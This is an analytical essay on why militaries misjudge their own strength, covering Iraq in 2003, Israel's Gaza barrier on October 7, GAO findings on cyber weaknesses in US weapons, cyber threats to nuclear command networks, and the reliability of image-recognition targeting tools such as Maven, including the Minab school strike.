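There is better evidence of how Iraq's dictator Saddam Hussein was misinformed, because the United States captured his government's files when it invaded in 2003 and then questioned his officials. The main result was U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). According to one former official, Saddam heard around the end of 2000 that some seventy military vehicles would not run, and he told his son Qusay, who supervised the elite Republican Guard, to have them repaired. Mechanics took the money for the repairs, and an inspector found the vehicles cleaned, repainted and lined up in two rows. At a second inspection, drivers were to move them across the park, but none of the seventy would start. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, so he ordered that nobody tell Saddam otherwise.

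Iraq's weapons agency, the Military Industrial Commission, listed more than 170 research projects for 2002 and 2003. A senior official said that when Saddam asked for weapons Iraq could not build, the commission's leaders promised them and later showed him faked designs. Saddam's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said they lied to get money and cars. During the invasion, Iraqi commanders reported one success after another. The reports seemed plausible in Baghdad partly because American troops were bypassing the southern cities, which made it look as if the defenders had driven them into the desert.

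Saddam had helped create the weakness that his officers were hiding. He feared a coup more than an invasion, so he restricted training and troop movements and chose commanders for their loyalty. But he correctly judged that his air force was worse than useless against the Americans, and he had it hidden, with some of the aircraft buried in sand.

According to History News Network, American analysts questioned more than 110 officials and officers, and the US military believed their accounts because many were similar. That is a fairly weak reason, since they came from the same circle and shared an interest in blaming Saddam. Recordings made before the war are harder to dismiss. In one, a Republican Guard commander reviews the 1991 defeat and congratulates his men on dispersing to escape American Pershing nuclear missiles, which the United States had not deployed. Dispersing had made them easier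 targets for American tanks.

### The Gaza barrier

Israel's barrier along the Gaza border ran for about 40 miles, above and below ground. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* lists its radars, cameras, sensors and remotely controlled weapons. These were separate from the AI tools that Israel's forces use to choose targets. When a camera or sensor detected someone near the fence, communications towers relayed the signal to a control room, where a soldier could watch the picture, send a patrol or fire a machine gun mounted on the barrier. The army kept only a small force nearby to deal with anyone who got through.

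The cameras and guns depended on the same links, though they looked like separate defences. Suppose five cameras cover a stretch of fence and each has a one in ten chance of failing on a given morning. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If all five send their pictures through one tower, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of destroying it, the chance of losing all five is at least one in ten. Adding a sixth camera on the same tower would hardly reduce the chance of losing them all.

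The attack began at 6:29 a.m. According to the army's count in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, Hamas fired 3,889 rockets and used 57 drones, and about 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches, on average about one every 560 metres. Senior Israeli security officials told The New York Times within days that drones had knocked out communications stations, surveillance towers and remotely operated guns. Soldiers in the control rooms then received no alarms and no pictures of the fence, even from cameras that still worked. The attackers also overran the border base where many of the commanders were, which made it harder for the rest of the army to learn what was happening. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. The army needed hours to regain control of the border area.

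Perrow's theory fits this only in part. Losing one kind of equipment disabled others that were undamaged, and events moved too fast for the few troops nearby. But Hamas had looked for the weak point and attacked it, whereas Perrow's theory explains accidents by unlucky combinations of small faults. The army now believes that Hamas had been preparing to break the defences around Gaza since 2016. In 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a version of the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". The New York Times later reported that the document called for drones to disable the cameras and automated guns, and that Israeli officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities.

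### What the Israeli inquiries found

The Israeli army published its first findings in February 2025 and planned to present 41 investigations of particular incidents to the affected communities over the following weeks. According to FDD's *'IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians'* (2025), the army concluded that it had failed to protect civilians and "was not prepared for a large-scale surprise attack". It also found that it had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone" (Dawn, 2025). The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published its own findings a few days later, including that Israel had thought the barrier was more fortified than it was (Michigan Public, 2025).

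According to an army inquiry described by Ynet, the barrier gave a false sense of security, and because commanders trusted it, they stationed fewer soldiers along the border. They also believed that military intelligence "knew everything" and would warn them of anything large. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the force on the border was the minimum for everyday threats.

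Israel treated its intelligence, barrier and troops as backups for one another. With good warning, a small force would be enough because reinforcements could arrive in time, and the barrier would delay attackers if the warning came late. Israel then used its confidence in the intelligence and the barrier to justify cutting troops. When the warning did not come and the barrier failed, very few troops were left to stop the attack.

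Past success had made the mistake easier to make. DW reports that after the 2021 war with Hamas, the army concluded that its underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. This may well have been true, since the barrier, according to Ynet, forced Hamas to look for ways in that did not use tunnels. But while the army had good evidence that it could stop a few men coming through a tunnel, it had none that it could stop thousands crossing above ground.

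Much of the failure was also a misunderstanding of Hamas rather than of Israel's own forces. Fox News reports that, according to the findings, the army thought Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that its rockets were the main danger. If that had been right, the thin defences would probably have been enough.

### Dictatorships and democracies

People often explain failures like Russia's by saying that dictators punish bad news and so never hear the truth. One way to test this explanation is to check whether outsiders, who did not rely on frightened officers' reports, made the same mistake.

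| Case | Government | Were false reports a cause? | What outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003 | Dictatorship | Yes, well documented | American commanders judged Iraq's tactical abilities fairly accurately |
| Russia 2022 | Authoritarian | Probably, though the evidence is stronger for the period after the invasion | Many Western analysts overrated the army too |
| Israel 2023 | Democracy | The inquiries mainly blame shared assumptions | Hamas saw that it could break the barrier |

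Iraq fits the explanation best. U.S. Joint Forces Command found that American commanders had a better idea than Saddam of what Iraqi units could do, although the way he used those units often surprised them.

Outside analysts also overestimated Russia's forces. The day after the invasion began, RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* judged the Russian military "capable of defeating the Ukrainian armed forces", although it called the occupation of a hostile country a major gamble. RUSI's *Operation Z*, published that April, admitted having shared the fear that Ukraine's conventional army would be destroyed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think that outsiders counted equipment, paid too little attention to training and leadership, and mistook the best Russian performance they had seen for the norm. This last mistake can produce a large error even if nobody lies. If the quality of units is spread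 evenly from 0 to 100 and an observer sees only the best of nine, that unit will score 90 on average, while the average unit scores 50.

The Western mistake was partly connected to the Russian one. Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe that Russian troops trained largely in scripted exercises, and these can mislead foreign observers as easily as ministers. Gerasimov also boasted directly to foreigners. But many Western analysts misjudged the Russian army even though they had no reason to fear him. Fear probably made Moscow's estimate worse, but a Russian leader with honest subordinates could still have expected to win quickly.

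In Israel, officers could disagree with the government without risking their lives, and the press was free. The army still trusted the barrier too much, because most of the people who might have objected also trusted it. A comparison of three cases cannot show whether democracies make this kind of mistake less often. Democracies also publish more of their failures, so a simple count of known cases would make them look worse than they are.

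The governments differed more in what they did afterwards. Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, took responsibility and announced his resignation, and the army published findings on its failures within seventeen months. Gerasimov was still briefing Putin in October 2026 on victories that had not happened. Israel's inquiries were limited, because the army and the Shin Bet investigated themselves and neither had the authority to judge the politicians. When the army released its findings in February 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was saying that a national inquiry should wait until the war was over.

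Israel had also held a major inquiry before, when the Agranat Commission examined why Egypt and Syria had surprised the country in October 1973. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the commission found three of the faults the army reported in 2025: underestimating the enemy, missing the warning signs and being unprepared to fight.

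## Cyber weaknesses in American weapons and what officials knew of them

Israel learned how weak the Gaza barrier was when Hamas attacked it. The Pentagon can find some of its weaknesses before an enemy attacks, because it employs teams of hackers to break into its own weapons. By 2018 these teams had been breaking in for years, but many officials in charge of the weapons still believed their systems were secure.

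The fullest public account is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The auditors read reports of cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programmes, the services' test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to protect military networks. They named no weapons because the Pentagon classifies the weaknesses of particular systems, so readers cannot tell what kind of system each failure involved.

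### What the test teams did

Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational tests in those years had mission-critical weaknesses, meaning flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens while disrupting the system. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Most of this took only simple tools, some of them free on the internet.

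A test official told GAO that the time needed to guess a password, nine seconds in one case, is a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months on a system and would hardly care whether a password took hours or days. Some systems did better than others. One kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to the equipment.

Operators often did not know that anyone had broken in, so they could not have warned their commanders. One team worked for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made no effort to hide. When a team rebooted one system, briefly putting it out of action, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Several systems recorded the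 intrusions in logs that nobody read. According to a 2025 Army memo, a prototype command network also gave the Army too little view of what its users were doing.

Programmes also left known faults in place. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the next test team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed the contractor.

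### Why officials thought their systems were secure

Many officials based their confidence on security controls such as firewalls, encryption and limits on what each user may do. Officials from one agency told GAO they were confident in their systems but could not point to any test results. They instead offered a list of the controls they had installed, which does not show that the controls work. One system correctly restricted ordinary users, but a flaw elsewhere let them obtain an administrator's powers.

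Few weapons connect directly to the internet, and others thought this made them safer than office computers. But many weapons connect to other systems that do, and some programme offices had not fully mapped how their weapons take in information. An attacker can also combine several weaknesses that would do little harm alone. This is the interactive complexity Perrow described, with the addition of an opponent who is searching for the harmful combination.

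Officials whose systems had failed a test sometimes called the test unrealistic, saying that the testers had more access and information than an enemy would and had asked the programme office for design details. The complaint has some merit, since a foreign intelligence service would have to get those details itself. The NSA and the test organisations replied that the extra information makes up for the testers' deadlines and small budgets, which real attackers do not have. Their argument is stronger, partly because foreign spies had repeatedly broken into American defence contractors. Several of the weaknesses, such as unchanged factory passwords, also took no inside knowledge to find.

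Until about 2014, the Pentagon's main rules on what a new weapon must do did not require programme managers to plan for cyber attacks, so managers had little reason to look for weaknesses. Programme offices tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that nobody should assess them against a requirement they did not have. Test officials recalled that many people in the Pentagon did not think cybersecurity applied to weapons.

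The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) counted 400 cyber weaknesses across 33 systems in its report for 2013, or about twelve per system. According to Defense Daily, programmes could have found roughly 90 percent of them earlier in testing. GAO had warned in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems.

Secrecy kept much of this knowledge from spreading. The Pentagon typically classifies a weakness in a weapon already in service as top secret or higher. Officials running one heavily connected weapon told GAO that it was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification rules kept them from learning the weaknesses of the systems it was linked to. Officials who assessed weapons across the department could not tell one programme what they had found in another. Some operators lacked the necessary clearances, and some Navy ships had nowhere to store classified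 documents. This secrecy was better justified than hiding the 1960 nuclear plan from civilian officials, because a list of weaknesses would also help an attacker. But designers who had never heard of old flaws repeated them in new weapons.

### What the tests could not show

GAO hand-picked its nine programmes to cover each service and several kinds of weapon, so its interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of all officials were overconfident. The tests mostly covered weapons still in development, and programmes may have fixed some of the faults before the weapons entered service. The tests also did not show that an enemy had found the same weaknesses.

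In other ways the tests probably understated the problem. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Teams looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every weakness. They generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. Some could not test a contractor's network, or had to simulate the weapon's links to other systems.

A short test can show that a system is weak without finding most of its weaknesses. Suppose a system has 20 hidden weaknesses, and a team has a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a week. In two weeks the team has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one, and on average it will find about two. If the programme repairs those two, 18 remain, and an equally skilled attacker with a year will find about 17 of them. Repairing everything the test found would therefore do little to secure the system.

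### The record since 2018

In its follow-up, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing. But some of the contracts GAO reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, and the Pentagon later added only vague ones. This matters because contractors only have to deliver what their contracts specify.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, described a "widening gap" between the Pentagon's hackers and those of hostile states in its *Cyber Assessments* for 2019, which drew on nearly 40 assessments with military commands and services and more than 60 operational test events. Three years later, DOT&E reported that shortages of staff and resources still limited its ability to imitate such states. It also reported that relatively simple attacks by radio signal caused critical disruptions to missions in 2023. Its report for 2024 concluded that testers lacked suitable facilities,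 tools and expertise for cyber warfare and AI, according to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*.

The latest figures are better, but they are weak evidence of improvement. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged six of twelve systems able to survive attack, two partly able and four unable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, the office had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of twelve systems would pass by chance about one time in eight. The office also examines different systems each year, and it says its tests were limited in part because some networks and subsystems were off limits to the hackers.

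Two Air Force cases from the same report show how a service can deploy software without learning how secure it is. The first concerns the Air Operations Center, from which commanders run air campaigns. In February 2025, cyber testers visited one centre that had new software called Block 20 installed, but they could not collect usable data on it. DOT&E blames operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and inadequate support from the programme office. The Air Force kept deploying Block 20 in stages.

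The second is the Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System, which the Air Force uses to plan the movement of people and equipment to a war, much as Conrad's railway bureau used its timetable. In the system's main operational test in 2024, the Air Force's testers departed from the agreed plan and collected only survey responses, from users who were not representative. DOT&E could not tell from the surveys whether the system worked or could withstand a cyber attack, but the Air Force approved it for full deployment in December.

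Staff cuts have since reduced the test office's capacity to oversee such trials, according to Legis1, which cites a GAO report of June 2026. The office's annual reports show that large gaps remain, so senior officials can no longer easily claim ignorance of the general problem. It is harder to tell whether the managers of individual programmes have become less confident, because the reports mostly cover systems and tests, not managers' beliefs.

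### Engineers in China

Officials can also misunderstand who maintains their systems. In July 2025 Renee Dudley of the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Because the rules barred foreigners from handling such data directly, Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers and could not have recognised a harmful command. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, the escorts were formally in charge of something they had too little training to judge.

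Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer until 2024, told ProPublica that he had not known about it and probably should have. A spokesman for the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks at first could not find anyone who had heard of the escorts, but the agency later confirmed that it allowed them in some unclassified systems.

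A security plan that Microsoft gave the Pentagon in February 2025, which ProPublica described that August, helps to reconcile these accounts. Microsoft wrote that escorts would accompany staff without clearances, but did not mention that some of those staff were in China. An official could therefore have read and approved the plan without learning that they were there. The plan is better evidence than either side's recollection, because former officials had a reason to deny knowledge and Microsoft had a reason to claim that it had disclosed everything.

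Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first report, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered an outside audit. The reporting did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data or plant harmful code.

### Why attackers misjudge their own cyber forces

A state has trouble estimating what its own hackers can do, because a cyber attack usually depends on access to one particular enemy network. The enemy can close off that access without knowing it existed, by installing a routine update or replacing an old computer. A missile, by contrast, stays usable for years if crews maintain it, and the general staff can fire a few to learn how the rest will perform.

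Suppose a war plan needs hackers to have access to five enemy networks, and each month they have a 5 percent chance of losing access to each one. One month after they last checked, there is a 77 percent chance that they can still get into all five. After a year without checking, the chance is about 5 percent. Checking more often helps, but each check gives the enemy another opportunity to notice the hackers.

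A full test is riskier still. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that a state can openly display nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, but once it reveals a cyber capability, the target can repair or rearrange its network to defeat it. The attacker can rehearse on a copy of the network, but any wrong or outdated information about the real network will carry over to the copy. The Pentagon does examine some of its own tools, and DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* lists offensive cyber capabilities among the subjects of its 2021 assessments.

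An attacker may not know whether a cyberattack worked. If an enemy radar goes silent, the attack may have disabled it, the crew may have switched it off, or it may have crashed on its own. The operators in GAO's example could not tell an attack from an ordinary crash while sitting in front of the machine, and an attacker in another country has even less information. Defenders who discover intruders can also leave them in place and feed them false information, much as the Ukrainians misled Russian bombers with printed pictures of ruined hangars.

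The Pentagon has tried to make such estimates more systematic with COLE, a software tool that models an enemy network, searches for routes through it and predicts the effects of an attack in numbers. DOT&E presents it as the cyber counterpart of the tools that predict what a bomb will do to a building. But networks change more quickly than buildings, so COLE's predictions are only as good as the planners' latest knowledge of the network. According to DOT&E, the armed services also continue to field parts of US Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the collection of systems the command fights with, after insufficient tests.

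Because of these difficulties, a planner who counts every access his hackers have ever gained will overrate what they can do, while one who has seen several accesses lost may rule out an attack that would have worked. Little public evidence shows which mistake is more common, since attackers and victims usually don't publish the details.

### A penetrated nuclear command network

A nuclear command network consists of the sensors, computers and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a crisis between two states is more likely to lead to war if one has secretly broken into the other's network.

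Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a confrontation over an island. B has penetrated A's network and believes it can stop A's launch orders from getting through. A does not know this, so it assumes its deterrent is intact and expects B to back down. B fears retaliation less than A thinks, so it stands firm too. B would like A to know how weak A's position is, because A might then give way, but A would also repair the network.

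*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, begins to express this reasoning mathematically. It starts from the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve first, and adds uncertainty about whether one or both players can disable the other's missiles before launch. Researchers can use such a model to check whether the argument is consistent, but not to estimate how likely one side is to penetrate the other's systems.

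The argument depends first on B being able to gain access to A's networks. Lindsay (2020), writing separately, concedes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to such networks, and covert control over them, "cannot be overstated". A state with missiles, bombers and submarines may also have several ways of sending orders, and B would have to block nearly all of them, since a single submarine could destroy many cities. Lindsay also worries that interference well short of control could confuse A's leaders or disrupt the organisations that serve them during a crisis.

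B must also be very sure that its cyber attack will work. Suppose that B gains 1 from attacking A if A cannot retaliate, and loses L if A can. If the cyber attack works with probability e, B's expected result is e − (1 − e)L, which is positive only when e is greater than L/(L + 1).

| Loss from retaliation, compared with the gain | Confidence B needs before attacking |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 83% |
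| 10 times | 91% |
| 50 times | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Nuclear retaliation would surely do B many times more harm than gaining an island would do it good, so B would need to be almost certain that its cyberattack would work. It can hardly have good grounds for such certainty, because it cannot fully test the attack and may lose its access at any time. B would therefore usually start a war on this basis only if it overrated its cyber force while A overrated its deterrent.

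B can also make the crisis more dangerous by refusing to back down, even if it plans no attack. Suppose that when B stands firm, A gives way 19 times out of 20, and the other time there is a war. With a loss 100 times the gain, B needs only about 80 percent confidence in its hackers to justify standing firm, compared with 99 percent for a deliberate attack. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is more convincing for this kind of brinkmanship than for a planned first strike.

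The argument also assumes that A does not know its system has been penetrated. But a government that has read GAO's findings on ordinary weapons has reason to wonder whether its nuclear forces are vulnerable too, and DOT&E carried out a special assessment of the American nuclear command network in 2019. If A suspects a penetration but cannot find it, it will overrate its deterrent less. That might make A more cautious. It might also lead A to let lower-ranking officers launch, or to launch early for fear of losing the ability to do so, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

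Some scholars claim that uncertainty about weaknesses in nuclear command networks would push states to strike first, while others expect it to restrain them. Researchers have little evidence to choose between these predictions. Schneider (2026) complains that far too much of the writing on the subject rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyber weapons can do and how leaders would react.

The assumption that B must keep quiet is easier to defend. If B hinted that it had broken in but didn't reveal how, A would have little reason to believe the hint, since B could say the same thing without having any access.

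## Image recognition in targeting and the Maven system

Armed forces use image recognition software to search drone video and satellite photographs for possible targets, because they collect far more imagery than people can look at. The best-known American example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and used heavily in its war with Iran in 2026. Such software can fail without any fault that an engineer could identify, whereas the Pentagon's hackers could usually name what was wrong with a weapon, such as a password that nobody had changed.

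### From a picture to a score

Engineers train an image classifier on thousands of pictures that people have labelled with terms such as "launcher", "lorry" or "empty ground". A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of dots, with three numbers for each dot giving the strength of red, green and blue. A small picture of 224 by 224 dots comes to 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the totals to another layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. There are often dozens of layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as a row of wheels. The last layer gives one total for each label.

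A formula then turns the totals into scores that add up to 100 percent. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the totals are 2 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for empty ground, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The score for launcher is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 66.5 percent.

During training, a program compares these scores with the label a person gave the picture and calculates a penalty, which grows as the score for the right label falls. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the penalty, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process with the next pictures. A common type of classifier has about 25 million weights, and usually no single one stands for a wheel or a missile, so nobody can tell from reading them why it labelled a lorry as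 a launcher. Two classifiers with the same test results may depend on different features of the pictures, and will then make different mistakes.

This procedure does not guarantee that the score is a probability, even though it looks like one. If the classifier already gives the right label the highest score in every training picture, further training cannot improve its accuracy on those pictures, but it can still reduce the penalty by making all the totals larger.

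| Totals multiplied by | Launcher | Lorry | Empty ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The labels are in the same order in every row, so on new pictures the classifier would make the same mistakes each time, but with more confidence. Engineers can correct the overconfidence by setting aside some labelled pictures and shrinking the totals until about nine in ten of the labels that score 90 percent on those pictures are right. The classifier is then well calibrated, but only for similar pictures.

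The classifier's scores also have to add up to 100 percent across its labels. If its only labels are launcher, lorry and empty ground, it must divide the full 100 percent among those three even when the picture shows a combine harvester, and it may assign most of it to launcher.

As with the Patriot in 2003, even a good classifier can mislead when its targets are rare. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the pictures that show a launcher and 5 percent of those that don't. If half the test pictures show a launcher, about 95 percent of its flags are correct. With the same software, fewer than 2 percent are correct over a desert where one picture in a thousand shows a launcher.

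### The Air Force's missile detector

Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, gave an example of distribution shift in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program did well on images from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then tested the program on images from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" because it was right about 25 percent of the time while its confidence stayed at 90 percent.

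An officer who received a hundred such detections would have expected about ten mistakes but gotten about seventy-five. The officers in Friedman's survey were also overconfident, but much less so.

Simpson was speaking at a public event about a program that was still an experiment, and he gave round numbers without a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account cannot show which change caused the drop in accuracy. His account is still good evidence that a classifier's score can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply. The score depends on how strongly a picture matches patterns from training, and the classifier has no separate measure of whether those patterns still identify the object correctly.

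Simpson blamed the training data. The usual remedy is to collect more pictures from more angles, as makers of driverless cars do, but photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get than ones of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial pictures, which reproduce any wrong assumptions the developers have about how a missile looks to the sensor. Horowitz described the same problem with simulated nuclear attacks.

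### What explanation methods reveal

One way to find out which parts of a picture affected the result is to cover a small patch, run the classifier again and record how far the score drops. Engineers repeat this across the whole picture to make a heat map. If covering the launcher cuts its score from 95 to 20 percent, the classifier was at least responding to something in that part of the picture. If covering the dirt track beside it has the same effect, the classifier probably associates launchers with tracks and may miss one parked on a road. Engineers can use heat maps to find such faults before anyone relies on the classifier.

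A reassuring heat map is less informative because it shows which part of the picture mattered but not why. The classifier might be responding to the launcher's shape, its paint or the netting over it. If it is responding to the netting, it will also give a high score to a lorry under the same netting, and the heat map will look just as sensible. Each map also covers only one picture.

With other methods, engineers search inside the network for units that respond to something recognisable, such as wheels. They can then switch those units off and see whether the score changes, which is stronger evidence because it tests whether the units affect the score. But they can usually identify only some of what contributes to a score. To certify the classifier's behaviour, they would need to know how it responds to every image it might be given in use, including scenes an enemy has arranged to fool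 it.

### How many trials are enough

Engineers cannot read a classifier's behaviour from its weights, so they have to test it. A classifier that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a classifier does get through 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent.

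If the 300 trials covered 30 kinds of terrain and weather, with ten trials in each, the results for any one kind would be much less certain. Ten trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 26 percent, because a classifier that fails 26 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all ten.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Total trials needed to get this bound for each of 30 kinds |
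|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,000 |

A classifier that never failed in 29 of the 30 kinds of trial but failed one time in five in fog would have an 11 percent chance of passing all ten fog trials, and therefore all 300. Its expected failure rate across the whole test would be 0.7 percent, so a report that put the rate "below 1 percent" would be correct. But a commander who read that report and then fought in fog would see about twenty times as many failures as he would expect from it.

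The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight show the same vehicles in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. When engineers retrain the classifier, the earlier results are for software that is no longer in use.

A National Academies study for the Air Force concluded that users have as much say as developers and testers in how much testing is enough, and that they will compare the software with the way they did the job before. That comparison is reasonable because human analysts make mistakes too, but users need to know how both the software and the analysts perform in the conditions they expect to fight in.

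### Maven from drone video to the whole force

Maven was first meant to sort the huge amount of drone video from the wars against Islamic State and al-Qaeda, according to the Modern War Institute. A team of 12 people began work in April 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that by December they had sent their first algorithm to the Middle East to identify people, vehicles and buildings in video from small ScanEagle drones. A news story reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017) puts the algorithm's accuracy at about 60 percent after a few days and about 80 percent after just over a week, by which time the team had updated the software several times.

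Google did much of the early work on Maven and left after its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. The war in Ukraine gave the American army its first chance to try Maven in a conventional war, and Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who led the XVIII Airborne Corps, called the war "our laboratory". The Kyiv Independent, citing The New York Times, describes the results as mixed.

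After October 2023, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used object recognition to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking each one. It also tried algorithms that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but these did not work well, according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was saying that Maven made such recommendations in the Iran war, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. His description shows that commanders had begun to use the feature, but it is not evidence that the recommendations had improved.

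The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. The 2024 figures in the table come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year, and the Air Force Times was still relying on them in March 2026.

| Reported in | Software or people tested | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Maven's first algorithm | First days on ScanEagle video | About 60% |
| 2017 | Maven's first algorithm | Just over a week later, after updates | About 80% |
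| 2021 | Experimental Air Force program, separate from Maven | New sensor and angle | About 25% |
| 2024 | Maven | Overall | About 60% |
| 2024 | Maven | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
| 2024 | Human analysts | Overall | 84% |

The first trials, in 2017, used one kind of drone and a few broad categories, while the 2024 trials covered a harder task, so Maven did not necessarily get worse between them. The 2024 figures also do not describe the software that Central Command used two years later, because image recognition has improved and Palantir has kept changing its product. They are most useful for showing how much an average depends on the mix of conditions. If a quarter of the 2024 images were taken in bad weather and Maven identified 30 percent of those correctly, it must have identified 70 percent of the rest to reach 60 percent overall. At the same rates, it would score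 40 percent in a winter campaign where three-quarters of the images were taken in bad weather.

Another widely repeated claim is that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with twenty people, where the older cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports this, citing earlier research by Emelia Probasco, and adds that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

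This is an impressive gain in productivity, but it doesn't show how many errors each cell would have caught. If a cell has to approve 1,000 targets in a day, 20 people working all 24 hours can spend an average of 29 person-minutes on each target, while 2,000 people can spend 48 person-hours. Much of that larger effort went on moving information between systems, which software can do better, but some of it meant that another person looked at the file.

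In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven an official programme and told all the services to adopt it by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. More than 100,000 people were using it by then, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

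### The war with Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the pace as unprecedented in modern American precision bombing.

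On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Its account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who described a series of smaller mistakes, including outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI.

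The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Its walls, separate entrances and playground had been visible from above for years. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military.

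No public evidence suggests that a classifier mistook the school for a barracks, which would be a different kind of error. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not show that AI chose the school independently. Former military officials had already told Semafor in March that the fault lay with old data that people had entered (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

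Bloomberg found that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Checking a proposed target list used to take staff hours, and with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the Minab strike, the company added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly found some anomalies.

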